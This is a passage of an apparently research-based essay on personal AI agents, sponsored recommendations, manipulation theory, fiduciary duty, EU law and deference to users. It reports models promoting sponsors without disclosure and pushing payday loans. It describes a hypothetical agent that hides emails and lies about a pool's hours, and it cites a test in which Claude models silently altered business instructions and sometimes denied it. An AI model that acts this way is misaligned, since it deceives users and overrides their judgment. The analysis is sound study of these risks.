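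In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsor's flight anyway. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, but when models mentioned a sponsor's flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the least likely to recommend a sponsor in the first test, didn't disclose it 98% of the time.

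View from the Wing, a travel blog, objects in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the models were simply following instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one. The first point is right in that the experiment provides no evidence that ChatGPT or any other product steers its users this way. But the experiment shows that a company could get this behaviour from most models by adding a mild suggestion to their instructions, so users can't count on the model to protect them.

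*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials, but this figure depends on which AI judge scores the answers. Two other judges put it at 65% and 71% for the same answers.

The models didn't seem to weigh the company's profit against the user's. Varying the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed GPT-3.5's recommendations, but raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share of sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to around 90%. The model apparently followed the suggestion whenever the user seemed able to pay.

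A short request from the user nearly eliminated the effect. When users asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1%. This is less surprising because the request also told the models to choose by price, but asking them only to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors still cut the rate to 4%. With GPT-4o, the request for a table worked better than an instruction from the company to serve only the customer, which left the rate at 26%.

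This remedy suits someone asking for a flight. It is harder to use with a proactive agent, which chooses its topic before the user types anything. The user could give it a standing instruction to ignore sponsors, but Maier and colleagues tested only single requests. They also found a case where they expect well-informed users to be of little help. When a user described financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, both OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

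### Can people tell?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured people's choices, whereas the experiments above measured models' answers. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models. They had secretly chosen a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

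| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

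If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Placement alone therefore had little effect, while persuasion had a large one. The warning and labels reduced the effect of persuasion by only about 6 percentage points, and that reduction could be due to chance.

It is less clear that anybody was worse off. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, they should have been about as good as the others. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those who had been talked into their choice kept the book about as often as everyone else. The share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points once they learned about the sponsorship. Real sponsors might cause more harm, because the companies that can pay the most for promotion aren't a random selection.

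These results support OpenAI's decision to keep ads outside ChatGPT's answers, and they suggest that separating ads from answers matters more than labeling them. OpenAI's newer Sponsored Agents are closer to the persuasive chatbot. *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced in September that the company was testing these agents, which businesses sponsor to talk with people who click on their ads. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends roughly this arrangement, with a general assistant that serves the buyer and separate merchant agents that disclose their commercial role. People who click an ad at least know they are dealing with a business, but in Salvi's experiment, more than half of those who had a clear warning still chose a sponsored book.

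Some influence would be even harder to notice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how a shopping agent could favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. For example, an agent that asks about legroom but not budget makes an expensive flight a more likely choice. The study used simulated shoppers, so it shows a possible method rather than an effect on people. None of these experiments tested whether a sponsor could influence the order of a user's tasks.

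### An agent that replaces the feed

Personal agents could also make people less dependent on companies that sell their attention, as the philosopher Seth Lazar and colleagues argue in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (2024). They say today's recommender systems encourage mass surveillance, concentrate power in a few platforms, rely too much on users' behaviour and weaken people's control over what they see. They propose that people instead tell an agent in ordinary language what they value, and the agent searches many sources and selects material for them.

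In principle, this would address several faults of engagement ranking. The agent wouldn't need to infer a user's wishes from her clicks, and it could explain its choices in words she could dispute. It would also change how platforms compete. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), the user states a need before choosing a platform, and platforms then have to compete for her attention.

The main difficulty is that the company that makes and runs the agent may also profit from the user's attention. Meta, for example, makes Muse and also runs the Instagram and Facebook feeds that such an agent would replace. An agent that reads mail and calendars can collect far more information about its user than a feed does, so replacing feeds with agents could increase surveillance by the same company. Platforms can also try to keep rival agents out. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity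 to stop its browser agent from shopping on Amazon for users.

Lazar and colleagues describe what agents could do, so these products don't refute them. Their hope depends on who controls the agent's instructions. In the flight experiments, the sponsor influenced the assistant through instructions written by the company running it. If the translator ran an open-weight model on her own computer, she would write those instructions herself. Gonzalez has some of this independence, since he could presumably give his files to another model, but he still depends on Anthropic for the one he uses. Few people will want to maintain such a system, so most would need a company to do it for them, and that company would need an income.

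### Should an agent's maker owe its user loyalty?

Clients usually can't check a lawyer's or doctor's work, so the law makes these professionals fiduciaries, people who must put the client's interests ahead of their own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies should have similar but narrower duties, because they too know a great deal about their users, who can't see how the companies use this knowledge. Balkin would still let them earn money from advertising, as long as they didn't betray the trust they had invited.

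Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They call a system loyal to the extent that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose those that remain and put users' interests first. They suggest that loyalty could be a selling point because people would prefer an assistant that works for them.

Lina Khan and David Pozen reject Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of an American company owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argue that these directors can't also put users first if the company earns its money by holding users' attention and targeting ads at them. They contrast this with medicine, where a doctor may profit from an unnecessary test but the profession as a whole doesn't depend on acting against patients' interests. They also fear that the fiduciary label would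 make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking those companies up or restricting targeted advertising.

Balkin answers that directors already have to obey other laws even when doing so reduces profits, and a duty to users would be another such law. That deals with the legal conflict but not the practical one, because a company would still have a strong incentive to interpret its duty narrowly.

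Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, defends a narrower version, limited to assistants that people use over a long period. Lange argues that developers owe these users a duty of loyalty, even if the terms of service deny it, because developers control how the assistants behave and invite users to rely on them by designing them to seem attentive and concerned. A general assistant that someone has used for months and entrusted with personal information would ordinarily qualify.

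Lange distinguishes between three kinds of measure a company might use to improve an assistant. Feedback that tracks whether users benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty if the company knows the ratings are misleading but doesn't correct them because that would reduce engagement. Engagement measures tied to retention or revenue create a direct conflict of interest. Under fiduciary principles, that is a breach even if no user is harmed, just as a trustee who invests a client's money in their own business does wrong even if the investment succeeds.

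A company must remove such a conflict if it can. Otherwise it must keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design training and by letting outsiders review the results. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. Lange doubts that current methods can fully separate engagement from what training optimises, so companies may have to stop more often than they would like. In those cases, the duty of loyalty would restrict business models in the kind of way Khan and Pozen wanted from the start.

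Current law doesn't guarantee any of this. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) notes that an AI agent that refuses to tell a user about a competitor's product would legally be acting for the company that deployed it. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, including rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payments. That power would cover some hidden sponsorship, but it is much narrower than a duty to put users first.

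### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has several conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour, or actually does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
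- It thereby leads someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break this rule without intending any harm. According to the Act's introductory text, harm can build up over time, and ordinary, lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself.

The threshold of harm is high. The chatbot that secretly promoted books in Salvi's experiment might well meet the first three conditions, but choosing a different e-book is hardly significant harm. An agent that gradually filled the translator's evenings with sponsored jobs would be more serious, but a regulator would still have to show that deceptive or manipulative techniques caused the change and that losing those evenings harmed her significantly.

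The Digital Services Act has a lower threshold but covers fewer services. It bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Platforms must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at its users' request. An agent that reads one person's mail and reports only to that person doesn't seem to fit. If the agent's web search counted as a very large search engine, the company would have to offer a recommendation option without profiling and assess wider risks, but the rule on manipulative interfaces would still not apply.

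An older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, probably offers more protection against hidden sponsors. It covers any business that deals with consumers, and it bans misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a product or service, whether or not they cause significant harm. An agent that concealed a paid suggestion could break this rule, but it is less clear how the directive would apply to an agent that put a user's client ahead of the user's sister when no purchase was involved.

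The planned Digital Fairness Act may fill some of these gaps, but it won't restrain personal agents in 2026. The European Commission held a public consultation from July to October 2025 on problems including manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text before any of it can take effect.

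## When does steering attention become manipulation?

The EU's ban on manipulative AI applies only when a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Philosophers have mostly asked what is wrong with the way a manipulator influences people, whether or not it causes harm. Their disagreement about the answer matters for priority-setting agents, which influence people largely by choosing what to show them and when.

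Suppose the translator's agent does four things in one week:

- She starts to accept an invitation to teach an evening course, and the agent reminds her that in January she asked to keep her evenings free.
- A former client emails to ask for a quick chat. The agent has learned that she finds it hard to refuse this client, so it leaves the email out of her briefing to protect Thursday's deadline. Nothing in the briefing shows that an email is missing.
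- She has said that she wants to swim twice a week. The agent tells her that the pool closes at six, although it closes at eight, and she goes.
- The agent puts work above family in every morning's list. Nobody told it to do this. It learned that she accepts suggestions about work more often.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Most people share some of these weaknesses, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, while others are personal, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

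On this account, persuasion and coercion both influence people openly. A persuader offers reasons the other person can weigh, and a coercer leaves them only one sensible option. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint knows why they are doing it. Deception is a form of manipulation because a false belief can steer people without their noticing.

Susser and colleagues think the main harm of manipulation is to autonomy. Autonomous people can think through their choices and act on them, and they have values and goals they would endorse on reflection. They don't have to reflect on every decision, as long as they could. The translator can therefore follow her briefing without checking it and still act autonomously, provided she would accept the reasons behind it if she looked. She has no opportunity to look when the agent hides the client's email.

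The reminder about her evenings is open and repeats her own rule, so it isn't manipulative in this sense, but a very similar message could be. Susser and colleagues describe Uber telling drivers who tried to log off how close they were to an earnings target, which used the drivers' wish to reach a goal to keep them working. They add that many drivers probably understood what Uber was doing, in which case Uber may not have manipulated them.

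An influence can also become hidden because people stop noticing software they use every day. In the first week, the translator may wonder why the agent lists the contract above her sister. By the tenth week, she may no longer notice the order of the list.

### Indifference to reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk objects that manipulation is sometimes open. Suppose the agent writes, "Your sister will be so hurt if you don't answer today." The translator can see that it is trying to make her feel guilty, and she may give in anyway. Susser and colleagues would reply that this is usually a failed attempt at hidden influence, since people who recognise a tactic can allow for it. That reply seems too optimistic, because guilt can sway people even when they recognise the tactic.

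In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk called manipulation "careless influence". On this view, the manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see what reasons they have. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that Klenk later dropped the word "careless" because it suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. The newer name is the indifference view.

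This view suits software well because it can apply even when nobody hides anything or wishes the user harm. If a developer trains an agent to get its suggestions accepted, training will favour whatever wording and timing get the most acceptances. Some of those messages will give the user good reasons, but only because good reasons happen to get suggestions accepted.

The view may also count ordinary alerts as manipulation. At 10:40 the agent buzzes the translator's phone to get her attention, though the buzz itself gives her no reason to do anything. A defender could answer that the buzz directs her to the unsigned contract, which does give her a reason to stop work. Telling a helpful alert from a manipulative one then requires knowing why the agent chose it. The developer may be able to find out from the agent's training and instructions, but the user usually can't.

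An agent could be indifferent to reasons even when it explains itself, so an explanation can be useful without proving that the agent is trying to help its user decide well. Klenk (2023) argues in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* that revealing the factors behind an algorithm's output can itself be manipulative, and that the indifference view explains this better than a view based on exploiting weaknesses. For example, an agent might have several true explanations for putting the contract first and learn to show whichever one makes the translator stop asking.

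### Is some steering unavoidable?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudges in their book *Nudge* (2008) partly by arguing that someone always has to arrange people's choices. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level. Since the arrangement will affect what people eat, they argue, the cafeteria might as well choose one that is good for its customers. Likewise, the translator's briefing has to begin with something, and even an alphabetical list would put some tasks ahead of others.

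In their reply, *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that something always shapes people's choices but deny that this makes deliberate shaping harmless. They argue that someone who uses flaws in another person's thinking to get a particular result substitutes their own judgment for that person's. This reduces people's control over their decisions, even if every option is still open to them. Hausman and Welch think rational persuasion doesn't have this problem, and that some nudges are justified despite it.

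Their reply limits how far Thaler and Sunstein's argument can defend an agent. The briefing needs an order, but it doesn't need to put work first every day, and the agent could let the translator choose the rule. It also doesn't need to lie about the pool. Hiding the email arguably doesn't count as a nudge, because a nudge leaves people's options open. The translator could still find the email in her full inbox, but she has no reason to search for it.

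In *Hypernudge* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that data-driven systems make nudging more powerful by tailoring nudges to one person and adjusting them as that person responds. A cafeteria that nudges people by putting fruit at eye level does so for everyone, and regular customers can learn where the cakes are. An agent can learn that the translator ignores reminders before she has had coffee, gives in when she is tired and answers faster if a message mentions her reputation. If she learns to resist one approach, the agent can switch to another.

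Yeung mainly describes what makes hypernudges strong, and a strong influence can serve its target's own purposes. An agent that learned the best time to remind the translator about her evenings would also be a hypernudge. Yeung also doubts that privacy notices protect people enough. Susser and colleagues agree, arguing that people who are told about an attempt at manipulation would also need to know who was behind it, how it worked and what it was for.

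### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

These accounts were written about human manipulators, or companies that use software as a tool. But an agent can learn a manipulative habit that no person intended, and it is unclear whether software can intend anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem and identifies four markers of manipulation.

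Carroll and colleagues call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, intentionally and covertly. An incentive exists if the system would score better by changing the person, as in the translator's ten weeks of urgent tasks. The system shows intent if it behaves as though it were using the influence to get a result, and it is covert if the person doesn't know how it is trying to influence them. The definition doesn't require the influence to leave the person worse off, so an agent can manipulate its user for her own good.

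The words "as if" let developers test for intent without settling whether software has a mind. They could run the agent on a copy of the translator's mailbox, changed so that she easily refuses the former client. If the agent now shows her the email, it probably hid the one in the original mailbox because of what she would have done. If it still leaves the email out, it may simply rate requests for a chat as unimportant.

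### Where the accounts disagree

Applied to the four cases, the accounts give these results:

| Case | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Indifference to reasons | Acting as if covertly pursuing an incentive to change the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of her evening rule | No | No, if the agent shows it because it is relevant to her choice | No, because it is open |
| Client's email hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent gains from changing what she does |
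| False closing time for the pool | Yes, as deception | Yes | Yes, if the agent gains when she swims |
| Work always above family | Probably not, because nobody intends it | Yes, if acceptances alone determine the order | Only if the agent acts as though it were trying to change her |

The reminder is the easiest case, but it isn't completely innocent, because the agent chose which of her goals to mention. If it always mentions whichever goal will get her to follow its suggestion, it is indifferent to her reasons, even though every reminder is true and open. It could avoid this by also showing her any goal that favors the other choice, such as earning more.

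Hiding the email is easier to excuse than most hidden influence, because the agent is protecting her from a weakness. Susser and colleagues treat nudges that correct people's biases more favourably than nudges that exploit them, but their examples of corrective nudges, such as nutrition labels, are visible. The agent could have shown her the email with a note that Thursday's deadline was tight. She might still have said yes to the client, but she would have made the decision herself.

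All three accounts can classify the false closing time as manipulation. It is harder to say whether that matters, since the translator wanted to swim and did. Susser and colleagues discuss a well-meaning manipulator who gets someone to eat better, exercise and work hard. They argue that the manipulated person is healthier but no longer understands their own conduct, because the reasons they believe they acted on weren't the real ones. They accept that manipulating someone could be justified to save their life. Getting someone to the pool isn't comparable, especially when a true reminder might have worked. If the translator later finds out that the pool was open until eight, she may also stop believing the agent about contracts.

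The accounts disagree most about the ranking. It could harm the translator more than a single lie about the pool, but on the hidden-influence account it probably isn't manipulation, because nobody meant to steer her away from her family and she can see the order every morning, though not the rule behind it. The indifference view fits the ranking much better. Whether or not it counts as manipulation, the agent's priorities no longer match hers and she is worse off as a result, so a company shouldn't be able to excuse the ranking by showing that nobody intended it.

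A reviewer could also miss the problem by checking one briefing at a time. Putting a contract due at noon ahead of a letter to a sister is reasonable on any one day. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety tests tend to overlook harms that build up from individually acceptable outputs. They also warn against treating every change in a user as harm, because people often use an assistant in order to change. To establish harm, a reviewer has to identify the bad outcome and show that the assistant contributed to it.

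### What 1.5 million conversations show

The largest study of how assistants affect people's judgment in real use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by Anthropic researchers about their own company's product. They used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for signs that an assistant might lead a user to believe something false, to adopt value judgments that weren't really their own, or to act against their values. They call these effects disempowerment.

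A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion or the user repeatedly relies on the assistant for moral judgments. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

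Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. A personal agent that decides whether a user hears about her sister is handling the higher-risk topic.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for cases where the harm had happened. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages the assistant wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of users adopting value judgments that weren't their own. But they could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone whose values shifted without their noticing.

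With rates this low, small classification errors matter. On a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", the classifier's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That figure counts the two as agreeing even when the classifier chose "severe" and the human chose "moderate". The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The results are good evidence that severe cases are uncommon, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

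In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs also scored above average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or taken on judgments that weren't theirs, probably because those signs often included regret. People can evidently like help that weakens their judgment as long as they don't see a problem with it.

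In most of the conversations that raised concern, users had asked the assistant to tell them what to do or who was right, and they seldom pushed back. A priority-setting agent, by contrast, often raises topics unprompted, and its user may never ask why it chose them. The study covered single conversations, so it couldn't detect effects that build up slowly over a year of rankings.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

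Transcripts can't show what users would have thought without the assistant, so measuring its influence requires an experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

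Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because in everyday life a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument.

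The result helps explain a puzzle that Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, raised the week before. Language models are extremely persuasive in experiments, but Tadepalli found no evidence that they were changing many minds elsewhere. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a charity. They traced the advantage largely to how much information AI could supply quickly. When they restricted an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A chatbot that has to slip its arguments into a conversation about something else can't fully use that advantage.

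### Politics and the morning list

Covert steering by a personal agent may affect people more than a one-point shift in opinion suggests, because the agent can change what they do without changing what they think. If the agent puts her sister's emails where she won't reach them, the translator can answer her sister less and less often while still believing that family comes first, so a survey of her values would find no change.

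The translator also has less protection than a voter. Voters usually have some view on an economic policy already, and they hear about it from friends, newspapers and rival politicians. She probably has no settled view on whether an invoice should come before a phone call, and nobody else sees her mail to point out the agent's mistakes. The covert chatbot could also influence people only when its subject came up, whereas the agent ranks her tasks every day.

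Some experiments on everyday decisions have found larger effects. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most people asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. The conversation changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but barely changed their understanding of inflation or how certain they were about it. An agent's ranking would also influence what people do with their beliefs more than the beliefs themselves. In this experiment, though, the advice was open and people could ask for what they wanted to know.

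Hidden influence, which is closer to the kind an agent has, changed what many people did in two experiments described earlier. In Salvi's, a chatbot secretly promoted books, and in Yang's, an assistant quietly swapped people's letters. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that people were open to manipulation in decisions about purchases and personal conflicts.

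But advice doesn't always change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT or another person made no difference to how they split it. People may also resist an agent in ways that these short experiments couldn't capture. The translator, for example, sees the results of her choices, and her sister can complain. Prompts can also lose much of their effect within weeks, as the walking suggestions in HeartSteps did.

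The political experiment is therefore good evidence about arguments slipped into conversation but weak evidence about filtering and ranking. A more direct test of those would randomly change the order of people's own tasks for a few months, with their general consent, and compare how they spent their time with how they later wished they had spent it.

### Choosing to hand over judgment

A defender of these agents can reply that the translator chose this arrangement. She was tired of deciding what to do first and gave the job to software, as other people leave their investments to an adviser. Respecting her autonomy would then mean respecting that choice. This reply has merit. The smartphone users in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's study set limits on their own use and used their phones less as a result, and it would be odd to call them less free.

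In Sharma and colleagues' view, handing over judgment is disempowering only if people end up holding false beliefs, adopting values that aren't their own or acting in ways that don't fit their values. They compare the assistant to a doctor, who controls both a patient's access to treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. Doctors therefore receive long ethical training and follow principles that protect patients' choices and interests. The translator's agent similarly affects both what she does today and what she knows about her options, but it has no comparable profession behind it.

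Whether a user's choice justifies what her agent does depends first on what she agreed to. If she asks it to keep her inbox under control, she probably has newsletters and receipts in mind. Her request doesn't cover hiding a client's email because the agent thinks she is bad at saying no. If she had told it, "Don't show me anything from this client until Friday", hiding the same email would help her. She would know that there might be a message and could ask to see it.

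Her agreement could even cover the false closing time. Some people set their watches five minutes fast to avoid being late, and the translator could ask the agent to do something similar with the pool's closing time. She would then know that the times it gives her might be wrong, so the influence would no longer be fully hidden. A general request to help her exercise more wouldn't be enough, because she would have no reason to expect a lie.

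It also matters what kind of decision the translator hands over. In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that people could delegate routine, low-risk and reversible tasks almost completely, but that decisions about matters like health may need explanation or explicit consent. Some decisions lose part of their value when somebody else makes them. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the pictures for his walls even if an expert would choose better, and felt this more strongly about larger decisions, such as which career to follow and how to live. The translator may feel the same about keeping in touch with her sister. An agent can remind her to write, but if it decides when her sister deserves her attention, the letter is less of a sign of what she cares about.

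She must also be able to take the decision back. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who navigate by GPS can safely forget how to steer by the stars. The translator could also forget how to plan a week without losing much, but if she can no longer tell what she would have put first, she can't judge whether the agent is doing a good job. The agent must also recognise when she is taking a decision back. Ding and colleagues give the example of an older person who may have forgotten a dose of medicine or decided to refuse it. If the translator's agent treats every missed swim as forgetfulness, it will keep overriding her when she has chosen not to go, as she is entitled to do.

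Finally, the user's choice has to be her own. If the agent spent months making her feel that she couldn't cope without it and then asked for more control, her agreement would be weak evidence of what she wants. The same is true if she agreed to let the agent serve her interests while its maker earned a commission on what it showed her.

The translator could reasonably tell her agent to put work above family until a large project is finished in May. In June, the agent can't treat her silence as permission to continue, because she may not know how many of her sister's messages she has missed.

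## How should an agent defer to its user?

An agent defers to its user by letting the user's own judgment settle what matters, even when the agent disagrees. This is hard because users don't always give clear and consistent instructions. Most of the time the translator has given her agent no instructions, and some of those she has given conflict. In January she asked for free evenings, and in March she accepted an evening job.

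### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

A personal agent gets much of its behaviour from its language model, and some of the companies that train these models publish descriptions of how they want them to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's immediate request, the goal behind it, any unstated standards, the user's right to make their own decisions, and the user's long-term wellbeing.

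If a programmer asks for a bug fix that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still attempt the fix. If it notices other bugs, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, the translator's agent could mention that her sister has been waiting nine days for a reply, but should not reorder her list.

Askell and colleagues also don't want Claude to encourage people to depend on it against their interests. They accept reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection", and they want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it helps them and not out of compulsion. This standard amounts to following the user's considered preferences, and its weakness is that Claude has to guess them. Askell and colleagues warn Claude against paternalism and moralising, but mostly trust its judgment over fixed rules.

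OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

OpenAI wants to avoid two extremes, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). One is a model that follows instructions only literally, which makes it least useful in the cases its user didn't foresee. The other is a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which replaces the user's judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its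 prediction of what they'll eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made".

This rule is easier to apply than Anthropic's standard. The agent that hid a former client's email from the translator broke the rule, even if she would have thanked the agent later.

The revised Spec also covers memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred and shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. If something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user when a payee's bank details change.

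OpenAI addressed hidden objectives in March 2026, saying it wants its models to optimise for benefit to the user, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. An earlier OpenAI announcement warned against "steering users with an agenda". These rules apply to the model's own aims, so a company could follow them and still release whichever version of an agent kept people busiest.

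Anthropic and OpenAI both limit the user's authority over the model. Anthropic says Claude should generally follow instructions from an "operator", a business that builds a product on Claude, if the instructions plausibly have a legitimate business reason. Operators can also prevent users from changing some of Claude's behaviour. OpenAI similarly lets developers set limits within which users direct the model.

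### How closely models follow these documents

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted by KIberblick. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an agent running on GPT-5.4 often followed people's past choices rather than their written instructions when the two conflicted.

In a December 2026 test, two Claude models weakened or altered instructions without flagging the change much more often than 13 other models did. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave the models 145 clear and lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 made unflagged changes in 43% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, compared with an average of 6% for the other models. In legal work, the rate was 71% for the two Claude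 models together and 20% for the others.

Anthropic asks for the opposite in the bug example, where Claude voices its concern and then does as the user wishes. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes, Claude admitted in 75% of cases that it had substituted its own judgment. In another 20% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. A lawyer might welcome some of these changes, but only if they knew about them. The test used business documents, not task lists, but a model that makes such changes could also soften a user's priorities without telling them.

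### What interface designers recommend

Designers were working on deference long before language models. Besides giving a rule for when an agent should act, Horvitz's 1999 paper recommended that users be able to call up or dismiss an agent easily, and that an agent do less when it is unsure what the user wants. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners checked against 20 popular products. The guidelines include making AI systems easy to dismiss and correct, explaining why a system did what it did, letting it adapt only cautiously, and telling users when its behaviour changes.

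Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, apply this tradition to agents. They propose five principles, which they illustrate with an agent that books flights:

- **Specification:** the user and the agent establish what the user means. If the user asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight, the agent suggests a price limit, times and airports for the user to correct.
- **Process:** the agent acts, asks or pauses as the user would want. If the company's payment account has expired, permission to book the flight isn't permission to charge the user's own card.
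- **Evaluation:** the user can judge the result. "Your flight is confirmed" is less useful than a note that the flight lands 30 minutes later than requested.
- **Adaptation:** the agent carries forward only what still applies. A user who once accepted a more distant airport to save $100 may not want that rule for every trip.
- **Recalibration:** the user learns how far to trust the agent. Someone who expects it to remember a preference that it hasn't saved will stop checking too soon.

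Long and Chilton don't test the principles. Their most useful addition to the older guidelines is to treat repeated acceptance as weak evidence of what the user wants. A user may keep accepting a default because it's there, so Long and Chilton suggest that the agent ask, for example, whether to keep the $100 rule for future trips.

### Mechanisms and their costs

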